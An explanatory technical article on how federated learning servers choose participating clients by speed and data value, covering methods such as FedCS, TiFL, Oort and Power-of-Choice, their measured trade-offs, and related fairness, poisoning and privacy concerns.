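# Choosing participants in federated learning by speed and data quality, and the cost to fairness and security

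## How federated training works and what selection changes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends out the current model, and the devices train it further on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since users' messages and photos would make excellent training data, but users have good reason not to upload them.

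A client is a device or organisation that holds data and that the server may ask to train. A round is one cycle of selection, training and combination, and the clients the server selects for a round are its participants. When the clients are organisations such as hospitals, there are usually between 2 and 100 of them, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), and most can take part in every round. When the clients are phones, there may be millions, so the server has to select which ones train.

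The simplest way to choose clients is at random. Many proposed methods instead use rules that favor clients with fast hardware or useful data, because the model can then reach a given accuracy sooner. These rules can also leave some people's data out of the model, and a dishonest client or server can try to manipulate them.

### One round on a phone keyboard

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that trained the next-word predictor in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. The app stores examples on the phone. The training software starts only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home wi-fi, and it stops if any of these conditions lapses. A phone that meets them checks in with the server.

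Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one time window. The server typically picks a few hundred and gives the rest a time to reconnect. Each selected phone downloads the current model and a training program. It then works through its stored sentences, compares the model's guess for each next word with the word the person typed, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Finally, it sends back the adjusted model or, equivalently, the change to the model.

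The server then averages. In the method of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, a client with more examples counts for more:

new model = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the model that participant k trained, n_k is its number of examples, and n is the total number of examples across all participants. Suppose three phones hold 600, 300 and 100 sentences, and training gives them the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one of the model's parameters. The new value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30. The server averages every parameter this way, and the next round starts from the averaged model.

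The Gboard model had about 1.4 million parameters. Training took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, or about five days, and used 600 million sentences typed by 1.5 million people. Its top prediction was correct 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the older statistical model.

Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in production for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted data once and servers run the training inside secure hardware that hides the data even from the operator. Phones no longer have to be online together, so a slow phone can't delay a round. Most research on selection still assumes that rounds run on the device, and that design remains relevant wherever data may not leave the client even in encrypted form.

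### Why only a few hundred

Even a server with ten million phones would gain little by asking more of them to train at once. McMahan and colleagues saw diminishing returns from extra clients, and Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured the effect on four datasets of images and text. Going from 1 participant a round to 10 sped up learning a great deal, but the benefit mostly flattened somewhere between 10 and 50. The size of the population hardly seemed to matter, although fifty clients made up 10% of the training clients in one image dataset and about 0.015% in a dataset of posts from the forum Stack Overflow.

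Training accuracy can also collapse when a round has many participants. Charles and colleagues tested a handwriting task with settings tuned for 10 participants. They saw no collapses at that size, but with 800 participants, 80% of runs lost at least half their training accuracy in a single round. Capping the size of each participant's update prevented these collapses.

Privacy is a reason to use larger rounds. If the system adds random noise to hide individuals, a larger round spreads the same noise over more updates, which harms the model less. For this reason, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used at least 6,500 phones a round in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Their populations ranged from an estimated 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones, so even these rounds involved less than 1% of the phones at a time.

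### Random selection

Random selection gives every eligible client the same chance of being chosen. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do it. The server can draw a fixed number of clients, such as 100, without replacement, or each client can enter independently with the same probability. With 100,000 clients and a probability of 0.001, the second method yields 100 participants on average, but usually between 80 and 120 in a given round. A fixed size is easier to plan around, but a client can make an independent draw without the server. The Lotto system uses this property to guard selection against a dishonest server.

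Real phone deployments don't quite follow either method. Google's 2019 system drew a fixed-size random sample, but only from the phones that had checked in. Xu and colleagues chose a privacy method that doesn't need uniform sampling because the server has little control over which phones are available. They also set a timer on each phone so that, after taking part, it had to wait one or several days before taking part again.

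Daly and colleagues show the result most clearly, for a Japanese keyboard model trained under the earlier design. Over 38 days, training ran for 3,000 rounds with places for 6,500 phones in each, or about 19.5 million places in total. Some 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them filled all the places. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of taking part. So in practice random selection, the usual baseline for more sophisticated rules, already favors some phones over others.

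### How clients differ

If the server had dealt out all the training examples to the clients at random, each client's data would be a small copy of the whole, and it would hardly matter which clients trained. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Data on real clients are non-IID: their distribution differs from client to client. Avent and colleagues sort the differences into several kinds:

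- The inputs differ. Two people write the same word with a different slant.
- The labels differ in frequency. One group of users types certain emoji all the time and another never does.
- The same label covers different things. A photo of a parked car in winter shows snow in some places only.
- The same input calls for a different label. After the same three words, people in different regions type a different fourth.
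- The amounts differ. A heavy user may have vastly more examples than a light one.

Most experiments split an existing dataset by label, which imitates only the second kind, but real data probably mix all five. A selection rule that does well on a benchmark may therefore do less well in practice.

Participants' hardware differs too. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, found order-of-magnitude gaps in computing speed and network bandwidth among hundreds of phones from a real deployment. If the server waits for every participant, the slowest one determines how long the round takes, as the round-time model in *Fuzzy-FedAvg* (2026) shows. A participant slow enough to hold up the round is called a straggler.

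Bonawitz and colleagues report that 6% to 10% of participants drop out on average, so Google's server typically invites 130% of the phones it needs. If the target is 300, it invites 390, loses roughly 23 to 39, and can ignore the slowest 50 or 60 of the rest. This already mildly favors fast phones, though only after the draw.

The third difference is availability. Phones charge on wi-fi at night, and Bonawitz and colleagues found that the number taking part varied fourfold over 24 hours in a mostly American population. Since night falls at different times in different places, the hour of a round affects whose language the model learns from. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different times.

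### Time-to-accuracy

The usual measure of success is time-to-accuracy, the wall-clock time until the model reaches a stated accuracy. Lai and colleagues break it into two factors:

time-to-accuracy = number of rounds × average length of a round

Suppose random selection needs 500 rounds of 4 minutes each, or about 33 hours. A rule that favors faster phones and better data might need 300 rounds of 3 minutes each, or 15 hours. Training time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round, so two moderate reductions together cut it by more than half.

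Shortening rounds can also increase the number needed, which cancels the time saved. A server that always picks the fastest phones might cut rounds to 2 minutes but need 1,000 of them because the model keeps learning from similar data, so training would still take 33 hours. In tests by Lai and colleagues, choosing purely for speed shortened the rounds but could require more of them than random choice did, while choosing purely for useful data risked longer rounds. Readers therefore can't work out the total training time from a paper that reports only the number of rounds.

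To gauge how much better selection could improve training, Lai and colleagues trained two image classifiers with 100 random participants a round, drawn from more than 14,000 clients. They compared this with a hypothetical case in which the same images were spread evenly over just 100 clients, all of which trained every round. Random selection did far worse, both in rounds needed and in final accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates the possible gain from better selection, because the hypothetical case entirely removes the differences between clients, which no choice of participants can do.

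### Informed selection and its neighbours

Informed selection ranks or filters clients by measurements of their speed, their data quality or both. Selection methods mostly follow one pattern, which Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*. The server asks each client for a value, chooses participants based on all the values, and sends the model only to them. Some rules, such as Oort, also keep values from earlier rounds. Oort multiplies a score for a client's data by a penalty for slowness.

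Where the measurements come from matters a great deal for security. The server can time a client's replies itself, but it can't measure the training loss, which is how wrong the model is on the client's own examples, because it never sees those examples. The client has to compute the loss and report it to the server.

*Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection Methodology For Efficient Federated Learning* (Balivada, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Terraform, a newer rule that chooses clients by their updates to the model instead of their losses. In the best case, it reaches 47% higher accuracy than earlier methods.

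Two other steps look like informed selection. The first is an eligibility check, a set of pass-or-fail conditions that mostly protect the phone's owner from a drained battery or a data bill. These conditions don't rank the clients that pass, but they do affect whose data is used in training. Google's 2019 system required at least 2 GB of memory, and Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection.

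The other step, filtering harmful updates, comes after training. Németh and colleagues describe a method in which the server evaluates each returned model on test data the server holds and gives the poor ones less weight. The method maintained its performance with 10 malicious clients out of 50. Their survey classifies this as client selection, and the aims do overlap, but filtering doesn't shorten a round because the participants have already done the work. It also requires the server to see each client's model separately, which many systems deliberately prevent.

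### Attacks and protections

Poisoning is a client's deliberate corruption of the shared model. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) classifies poisoning attacks by aim and method. Untargeted attacks lower accuracy on all inputs, while targeted attacks cause errors only on certain inputs, which makes them harder to notice. The attacker can tamper with the training data or directly with the model it sends back to the server.

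A Sybil is a fake identity that an attacker uses to pose as many clients at once. Google's system let phones take part anonymously, so it could not check who owned them. It relied on Android's remote attestation, which checks that the device and the app are genuine. Attestation does not stop an attacker who controls real phones, as Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not help if the server is the attacker and makes up the clients itself.

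Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, because an update can reveal the data it was computed from. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple type of text model in which the update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have updates 5, 2 and 4, and the masks are 7 (first and second phone), 3 (first and third) and 9 (second and third). The phones send 5 + 7 + 3 = 15, 2 − 7 + 9 = 4 and 4 − 3 − 9 = −8. Each number hides the phone's update, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4. If phones drop out halfway, the full protocol lets the remaining participants jointly recover the missing masks. The protection fails if too many participants collude with the server.

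Even the sum of the clients' updates can leak information about one person. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that any result is nearly as likely without a given client's data as with it. The two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In distributed differential privacy, the clients add the noise themselves instead of relying on the server. Each participant adds a small share to its own update before masking it, and the shares add up to the required amount as long as the participants actually add them.

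### Two questions of trust

Whether the server's operators can trust what clients report matters more under informed selection than under random selection, which doesn't use reports. Németh and colleagues warn that a client that knows the selection rule can adjust its behaviour or its data to look attractive. This is a security risk because a poisoner needs a place in the round before it can do any harm.

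Phones in these systems have no practical way to communicate with one another except through the server, so an honest phone can't tell who else is in the round or how they were chosen. Avent and colleagues note that participants have to trust the server to choose fairly. A dishonest server can abuse that trust even when almost all clients are honest. Jiang and colleagues consider a population of 100,000 clients, 99% of them honest. The other 1,000 are more than enough for a dishonest server to fill a round of 300 with its accomplices, whereas a fair draw would include about three of them.

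## Measuring and preferring fast clients

A client's completion time has three main parts: downloading the model, training on the client's own examples and uploading the result. The formula in *Fuzzy-FedAvg*, a study of selection for recognising emotion in speech, adds a term for network delays:

completion time = S_down / R_down + (D × e × C) / f + S_up / R_up + delay

S_down and S_up are the sizes of the downloaded and uploaded model, and R_down and R_up are the download and upload speeds. The client has D examples and makes e passes over them. Each example needs C processor cycles, and the processor completes f cycles per second.

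Nishio and Yonetani (2018), in *Client Selection for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Resources in Mobile Edge*, simulated clients training an 18.3-megabyte model over a cellular network. At the average connection speed of 1.4 megabits per second, uploading the model took about 105 seconds. Each client went through its images five times, which took from 5 seconds, for a client with 100 images that processed 100 a second, to 500 seconds, for one with 1,000 images that processed 10 a second. A client can therefore be fast simply because it has little data.

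Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, timed real devices as they trained a small model to recognise spoken keywords:

| Part of completion time | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 5.1 s | 9.6 s | 15 s |
| Training | 26 s | 180 s | 270 s |
| Starting up and shutting down | 24 s | 36 s | 40 s |

Training time varied most, partly because some devices had more examples. The exchanged data came to only 1.3 megabytes, and connection speed would matter more with a larger model.

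### Where the server gets its figures

The server can estimate a client's speed most directly from its past response times. It sends out a task and records how long the result takes to come back. This gives only the total time, but the server doesn't need a breakdown to predict how long a client will hold up a round.

The device model is a cruder guide to speed, because it suggests how fast the processor is but not how many examples the phone holds or how good its current connection is. Google's 2019 system logged phone models and the timing of each phase of a round, but Bonawitz and colleagues used these logs to monitor the system and selected phones at random.

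A server can also ask clients for the information it needs to estimate their speed. In Nishio and Yonetani's method, clients report their spare computing capacity, the number of relevant examples they hold and the quality of their wireless link. The server estimates upload time from the link quality and training time from the other two figures. This works even for a client that has never taken part, but a client can falsify its report.

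Suppose a server has these estimates for ten clients, in seconds:

| Client | Download | Training | Upload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| E | 5 | 45 | 10 | 60 |
| F | 10 | 35 | 20 | 65 |
| G | 5 | 55 | 10 | 70 |
| H | 10 | 45 | 20 | 75 |
| I | 10 | 80 | 20 | 110 |
| J | 30 | 50 | 70 | 150 |

If all ten take part, the round lasts 150 seconds, because the server has to wait for J. Without I and J, it lasts 75 seconds. Dropping H as well would save only 5 seconds more, so most of the gain comes from dropping the few slowest clients.

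### Fitting clients under a deadline

Nishio and Yonetani's rule, FedCS, fixes the length of the round and fits in as many clients as possible. The server asks a random group of clients for their figures, 100 out of 1,000 in the experiments. It then builds a list:

1. For each remaining client, estimate how much longer the round would last if that client joined.
2. Take the client that adds the least time. Keep it if the round would still end before the deadline, and discard it otherwise.
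3. Repeat until no clients remain.

Clients upload one at a time but can train while others upload, so the time a client adds depends on which clients are already on the list. Leaving downloads aside, suppose each upload takes 20 seconds. Client 1 trains for 30 seconds and finishes uploading at 50 seconds. Client 2 trains for 45 seconds, so it is ready before client 1 finishes. It adds only its upload time and finishes at 70 seconds. Client 3 trains for 100 seconds and finishes at 120. With a deadline of 100 seconds, the server keeps clients 1 and 2.

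The comparison method picked clients at random, used the same deadline and threw away late updates. With three-minute rounds for both methods and IID data, FedCS reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, in 133 minutes, while random selection took 209. On a set of clothing images, FedCS reached 85% in 34 minutes, while random selection took 67. FedCS was faster because it collected an average of 7.7 updates per round, compared with 3.3 for random selection.

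The deadline needs careful tuning. With one-minute rounds, FedCS ended at only 50% accuracy on the photos because few clients could finish in time, as uploading the model took 17 seconds even on the best connection. With ten-minute rounds, it took 282 minutes to reach 75%, longer than random selection took with three-minute rounds.

Errors in the server's speed estimates also matter. Nishio and Yonetani varied each client's actual speed around the value the server used for planning. They concluded that the variation had no great effect, but on the photos a standard deviation of 20% raised the time to 75% accuracy from 133 to 178 minutes, which removed more than half of the lead over random selection. The effect on the clothing images was small.

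FedCS also outperformed random selection when each client held only two of the ten categories, with a final accuracy of 54% on the photos against 31%. However, the simulation assigned processor speeds, locations and image categories at random, so slow clients were no more likely than fast ones to hold particular kinds of images. Gouissem and colleagues warn that in practice the more capable devices may not hold representative data, and *Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (2019) describes FedCS as vulnerable to non-IID data.

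### Grouping clients into speed tiers

A server can also save time by having slow clients train together instead of excluding them. *TiFL* (Chai, Truex and colleagues, 2020) starts with several profiling rounds in which every client trains and the server records how long each takes to respond, up to a limit. The server excludes clients that hit the limit every time and divides the rest into groups of similar speed, called tiers. In each training round, it picks one tier and draws participants at random from it.

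Chai and colleagues tested grouping clients by speed, with 50 clients in five equal tiers and 5 participants per round. Under ordinary random selection, 69% of rounds would include at least one of the ten slowest clients. If the server instead draws each round's participants from a single tier and picks every tier equally often, 20% of rounds involve the slowest tier, and every client still trains as often as before. Chai and colleagues report that this made training on CIFAR-10 more than six times as fast. Grouping alone can't explain all of that gain, because if each tier's speed is constant, it can make training at most 69 / 20, or about 3.5, times as fast.

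Always selecting clients from the fastest tier completed 500 rounds almost 11 times as fast as random selection. Accuracy fell very little when clients differed only in hardware, but it fell more when the fastest tier also held less data.

The full system therefore starts with all tiers equally likely to be picked and adjusts the odds during training. At regular intervals, the server checks whether the model has stopped improving on the current tier's test data. If so, it raises the odds for tiers where accuracy is low. Each tier also has a fixed number of credits, which limits how often the server can pick it and so keeps the slow tiers from taking up too much time. *FedAT* (2020) points out a drawback of this design, which is that the server has to periodically collect test accuracies from all clients.

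On a handwriting dataset with 182 clients, the adaptive rule finished 2,000 rounds seven times as fast as random selection and reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for random selection. Using only the fastest tier was quicker still but lowered accuracy by almost 10%. Using only the slowest tier gave a more accurate model than using only the fastest, because the slow clients had more data.

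### Inviting more clients than the round needs

Over-selection, Google's practice of inviting 130% of the clients it needs, requires no measurements in advance. With a target of 100, the server keeps the first 100 replies and discards up to 30 of the 130, or 23%.

Every client is equally likely to be invited, but slow clients are less likely to have their updates used. Suppose 20% of clients are slow, the others always finish before them, and nobody drops out. An average round then has 26 slow and 104 fast invitees, so the fast ones usually fill all 100 places. Allowing for chance variation in the draw, slow clients supply about one update in 200. Dropouts raise this share. If 10% of invitees fail at random, only about 94 fast clients remain, and the server has to accept six or seven slow ones.

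Over-selection can save a lot of time. Hard and colleagues simulated training on posts from Stack Overflow, inviting 120 clients for every 100 places. Across 2,000 rounds, over-selection cut the average round from about 30 minutes to under 3, while overall accuracy fell only from 25.4% to 25.2%. Slow clients in this simulation differed from the others mainly in having more posts. When slow clients held distinct kinds of data, over-selection usually lowered accuracy.

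Chai and colleagues object that the 30% margin is arbitrary and needs tuning. If a round includes more stragglers than the margin covers, the server must still wait for them, as *FedAT* notes. The discarded clients also waste battery power and bandwidth, which FedCS avoids by choosing clients before the work starts.

### Penalising lateness

A penalty lets a slow client take part but makes it less attractive or less influential. Oort, for example, lowers a slow client's utility score. *Fuzzy-FedAvg* penalises lateness after training, using a deadline of 8 seconds in its simulations:

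- A client that finishes within 1.25 times the deadline (10 seconds) counts fully in the current round.
- A client that finishes between 1.25 and 1.5 times the deadline (10 to 12 seconds) counts in the next round, with its weight multiplied by 0.9.
- A client that takes longer may not take part for two rounds.

Speed also affects which clients the server picks. Each client reports its training time, its accuracy and how far its training changed the direction of the model's parameters, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The server multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and picks the clients with the highest totals. If the weights are 6 for time, 3 for accuracy and 0 for change, a client that scores 5 for time, 2 for accuracy and 3 for change gets 36 points, while one that scores 2, 5 and 5 gets 27. The server learns the weights by trial and error, based on how the shared model develops.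 Clients that have just taken part sit out three rounds.

The main test ran for 80 rounds, each with 8 of 30 simulated clients, on two emotional speech datasets with strongly non-IID data. Recall here is the share of each emotion's clips that the model labels correctly, averaged over the emotions so that rare ones count equally. FedProx and SCAFFOLD change how clients train but select them at random, and Power-of-Choice favours clients with a high training loss.

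| Method | Recall, IEMOCAP | Time, IEMOCAP | Recall, CREMA-D | Time, CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, random selection | 0.394 | 669 s | 0.346 | 1,236 s |
| FedProx | 0.412 | 482 s | 0.403 | 854 s |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.501 | 432 s | 0.479 | 783 s |
| Power-of-Choice | 0.503 | 374 s | 0.413 | 883 s |
| Oort | 0.365 | 468 s | 0.378 | 845 s |
| Fuzzy-FedAvg | 0.437 | 505 s | 0.418 | 616 s |

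Fuzzy-FedAvg was faster and more accurate than plain federated averaging, but on IEMOCAP, SCAFFOLD beat Fuzzy-FedAvg on both measures. FedProx and SCAFFOLD select clients at random, as federated averaging does, yet on IEMOCAP they finished the same number of rounds 28% and 35% sooner than it did. The 24.5% of time that Fuzzy-FedAvg saved there may therefore not be due to selection. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

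A separate timing test used more realistic device profiles from *FedScale*, a benchmark suite by Lai, Dai and colleagues (2021). Training time fell by 81.2%, from about 30,100 to 5,200 seconds. This is again the time to complete 80 rounds, not to reach a given accuracy.

### Do shorter rounds mean shorter training?

The argument for preferring fast clients is that the slowest client determines how long a round takes, so leaving out slow clients shortens every round and therefore the whole training.

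One assumption behind preferring fast clients is that the server waits for the slowest participant, as it does in ordinary synchronous rounds. Hard and colleagues cite a production system in which the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average client's work. *Papaya* (2021), by that system's developers, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, describes an asynchronous design in which the server adds updates as they come in. A slow client then doesn't hold up the others, so excluding it gains much less.

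The argument also depends on the server predicting which clients will be slow. Processor speed is fairly stable, but a connection can change within minutes, and the FedCS results on the photos show how much forecasting errors can reduce the gain. Over-selection avoids this problem because the server waits for the first clients to finish.

The weakest premise is that the number of rounds stays about the same. In the example with ten clients, dropping I and J halves the length of each round, so training gets shorter only if the number of rounds less than doubles. Dropping J alone cuts each round from 150 to 110 seconds, and 36% more rounds would cancel that gain.

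Lai and colleagues explain that the number can rise because earlier participants may already have over-represented the kind of data that fast clients hold. If A to H are new phones whose owners write in much the same way, each extra round teaches the model little that is new. *Fuzzy-FedAvg* offers indirect support. Its recall on CREMA-D fell from 0.418 to 0.298 without the three-round rest period that forces the server to vary its choices.

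In the worst case, no number of rounds is enough to reach the target accuracy. When Chai and colleagues trained a handwriting model on only the fastest tier, it stopped improving while still almost 10% less accurate. It never reached 80%, so its time-to-accuracy for that target was infinite despite the short rounds. With the adaptive rule, the model passed 80% because the rule kept selecting clients from the slower tiers.

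## Measuring the value of a client's data

A slow client can be worth waiting for if the model still has much to learn from its data. The server never sees the data, so it needs an estimate of how much the data would improve the model now, called the client's statistical utility. The estimate must take little computation to update as the model changes.

### Importance sampling

A training example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, showing how the loss on that example would change if the parameter moved slightly. The gradient's norm is its length, so a gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Training on an example with a large gradient norm changes the model a lot, while training on one the model already handles well changes it very little.

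Importance sampling means drawing the influential examples more often. Lai and colleagues apply the idea to whole clients. Under the ideal rule, the chance of picking a client is proportional to its importance:

importance = n × √((g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n)

Here n is the client's number of examples and g₁ to gₙ are their gradient norms. The square root is the root-mean-square of the norms, a kind of average in which large values count for more. Suppose one client has 100 examples, half with a norm of 3 and half with a norm of 1. Its root-mean-square is about 2.24, so its importance is 224. Another client has 300 examples, all with a norm of 0.5, so its importance is 150. The first client is about one and a half times as likely to train, even though it has fewer examples.

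Drawing influential data more often reduces the variance of the sampled gradients, which helps a single training step move the model closer to its best parameters. The proof of this requires the expected gradient to stay the same, so data drawn twice as often must count half as much each time. Oort chooses participants but doesn't reweight their updates, so the theory motivates its rule but doesn't guarantee the same benefit.

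The ideal rule takes too much computation to use. Phones train on small batches, such as 32 examples, and the software calculates one gradient per batch, not one per example. Getting the norm of each example's gradient would take a separate, slow pass over the client's data. The norms also change whenever the model does, so clients would have to repeat the work.

### Replacing the gradient with the loss

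Training does produce a loss for every example. For a model that sorts inputs into categories, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. Lai and colleagues put these losses where the gradient norms were:

statistical utility = n × √((loss₁² + loss₂² + … + lossₙ²) / n)

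A client with 200 examples, 150 with a loss of 0.1 and 50 with a loss of 2.3, gets a statistical utility of about 231. A client with 400 examples that all have a loss of 0.3 gets 120, although it has twice as much data.

Replacing the gradient norm with the loss is the heuristic step. Lai and colleagues support it with a theorem from earlier work on ordinary training, which gives an upper bound on an example's gradient norm that rises with its loss. An example with a low loss therefore can't have one of the largest gradients, though one with a high loss may still have a small gradient. The rest of the support comes from earlier experiments, in which sampling by loss reduced the variance about as well as sampling by gradient norm.

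Lai and colleagues also tried the gradient norm of each batch, which looks closer to the ideal measure. Selecting clients this way beat random selection but did worse than selecting them by loss. The gradients of different examples can point in different directions and partly cancel, so the norm of a batch's gradient is a poor guide to the gradient norms of its examples.

Reporting the loss reveals little about a client, because the server receives only one total. A client that wants more privacy can add random noise to that total. Oort still outperformed random selection when the noise had a standard deviation five times the average true value. That is good for privacy, but it raises a doubt about the loss as a measure of data value. Unless clients' utilities vary very widely, that much noise makes the ranking nearly random, so some of Oort's advantage must come from something other than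 the loss.

### Power-of-Choice

Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, analysed what happens mathematically when a server prefers clients with a high loss. Their rule, Power-of-Choice, has three steps:

1. The server draws a group of candidates at random. Clients with more data are more likely to be in it.
2. It sends the current model to the candidates, and each reports its average loss on its own examples.
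3. The candidates with the highest losses become the participants.

If six candidates report losses of 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.7, 2.1 and 1.2 and the round has three places, the clients with losses of 2.1, 1.6 and 1.2 train. The preference for high-loss clients gets stronger as the candidate group grows. If there are only three candidates for the three places, selection is a random draw weighted by data size, but if every client is a candidate, the server always picks the clients with the highest losses in the population.

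Candidates that aren't selected have still had to download and run the model, so Cho and colleagues propose two versions that require less work. In one, each candidate estimates its loss from a single random batch. In the other, the server uses the loss that each client sent with its last update, and assigns an infinite loss to clients that have never trained, which gives them priority.

The analysis gives an upper limit on the model's error after T training steps. Error here means how far the model's loss on all clients' data is above the lowest loss that any single model could reach. In simplified form:

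error ≤ (A / ρ + B) / (T + γ) + C × Γ × (ρ′ / ρ − 1)

A, B, C and γ don't depend on which clients the server prefers. The other symbols are:

- ρ and ρ′ describe how strongly selection favours clients with room to improve, meaning that their current loss is far above the lowest loss they could reach with a model of their own. Random selection has a value of 1. ρ is the lowest value that can occur during training, and ρ′ is the highest value at the best shared model.
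- Γ measures how much clients' data differ. It is zero if one model can serve every client as well as a model of its own.

The first part of the limit shrinks towards zero as training continues. A stronger preference raises ρ and makes this part smaller, although it doesn't reduce B. The second part is a bias towards the preferred clients. It doesn't depend on T, so further training can't remove it. If ρ is 1.5 and ρ′ is 1.8, the last bracket equals 0.2. Under random selection, ρ and ρ′ are both 1 and the bias is zero.

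The formula gives only an upper limit on the bias, so the bias may be small in practice. Cho and colleagues suspect that it stays small because the preference for clients with high losses weakens as those losses fall. Their proof also assumes loss functions with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

They tested the rule on clothing images spread very unevenly over 100 clients:

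| Selection | Participants per round | Rounds to 60% accuracy | Computation per round | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 172 | 0.43 s | 71.2% |
| Random | 3 | 234 | 0.36 s | 64.9% |
| Power-of-Choice, 6 candidates | 3 | 89 | 0.48 s | 76.5% |
| One-batch version, 6 candidates | 3 | 80 | 0.37 s | 76.6% |
| Last-reported-loss version, 50 candidates | 3 | 98 | 0.37 s | 76.6% |

On the uneven data, the versions that need less computation were as accurate as the full rule. With more evenly spread data they were slightly less accurate, though still better than random selection. Choosing from six candidates worked better on the uneven data than choosing from larger groups, which fits the prediction that strongly favoring certain clients adds bias when clients differ a lot. The later conference version, *Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Jee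 Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2022), reports an overall gain of up to three times faster convergence and 10% higher accuracy.

Balivada and colleagues got much worse results with the rule when they compared it with random selection on the CIFAR-10 photos, at three levels of unevenness. Power-of-Choice reached 47.8%, 27.4% and 24.5% accuracy, while random selection reached 67.8%, 58.2% and 54.7%. Many clients in these tests held photos of almost only one category, so Γ was probably large. Preferring clients with high loss can evidently reduce accuracy severely when clients have little in common.

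### Three clients with the same loss

A client's loss can be high for several reasons. Suppose a server trains a model to sort photos into ten categories. Three clients each have 200 photos, and the model assigns a 10% probability to each photo's recorded label, so the loss on every photo is 2.3.

- The rare-class client has clear, correctly labelled photos of a category that few other clients hold.
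- The mislabelled client has ordinary photos of cats, but a software fault has labelled them all as dogs.
- The unpredictable client has photos so dark that nobody could tell what they show. The best any model can do is to give each of the ten categories a probability of 10%.

Only the rare-class client should be preferred, because training on its photos would help the model recognise a class it has not yet learned. Training on the mislabelled client's photos would make the model confuse cats with dogs, and training on the unpredictable client's data would not improve it. Yet all three clients have a statistical utility of 200 × 2.3 = 460, and Power-of-Choice would also rank them equally.

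Even the ideal rule wouldn't separate them reliably. The dark photos all have sizeable gradients, but they pull the model in different directions and cancel out over the whole set. The importance formula uses only the length of each gradient, so it doesn't account for the cancellation.

The analysis by Cho and colleagues contains a better measure than the one their rule uses. In the formula for ρ, what counts is a client's current loss minus the lowest loss it could reach. Power-of-Choice uses the current loss alone, because a client would have to train a complete model of its own to find its lowest loss. With plausible values for that lowest loss, the three clients would look like this:

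| Client | Current loss | Lowest possible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-class | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Mislabelled | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Unpredictable | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The subtraction exposes the unpredictable client, as long as the model can't memorise its photos, but it misses the mislabelled client because a model can easily learn to call cats dogs. The method relies on every recorded label being correct, so refining the mathematics won't solve this problem. The server needs outside evidence of the correct labels.

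Lai and colleagues tested Oort with wrong labels by randomly changing the labels of image data, either for all the examples on some clients or for some examples on every client. The wrong labels gave the affected clients artificially high utility. Oort, which has safeguards such as a cap on scores, still outperformed random selection at every level of corruption they tried. Even so, it may not have been able to tell wrong labels from rare ones.

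### Correcting outdated losses

The server receives a client's loss only when the client trains, so most of its stored losses are out of date. Twenty rounds after a client reports a loss of 2.3, its actual loss may be 1.0 because the model has learned from similar clients.

*FedCLF* (Wijethilake, Mahmood and Sheng, 2025), a method designed for networks of vehicles, corrects for this with a calibrated loss. The server keeps the reported loss for clients that trained in the last round. For all others, it multiplies the stored loss by the ratio of the shared model's latest loss to its loss one round earlier. If the shared model's loss has dropped from 1.00 to 0.95, a stored loss of 2.0 becomes 1.9.

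The correction takes little computation but is crude. All the clients that sat out the last round get the same factor, so it can change how they rank against the clients that have just trained, but not against one another. The formula uses the ratio of losses, while the published pseudocode uses the ratio of accuracies. When the model improves, its loss usually falls and its accuracy rises, so one version lowers the stored values and the other raises them. Wijethilake and colleagues don't state which version they tested.

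A simulation used 50 clients with CIFAR-10 photos and chose 5 for each of 100 rounds. With moderately uneven data, choosing clients by calibrated loss gave about 2% higher accuracy than choosing by uncorrected loss and 4% higher than choosing at random. With evenly spread data, the three methods gave similar results.

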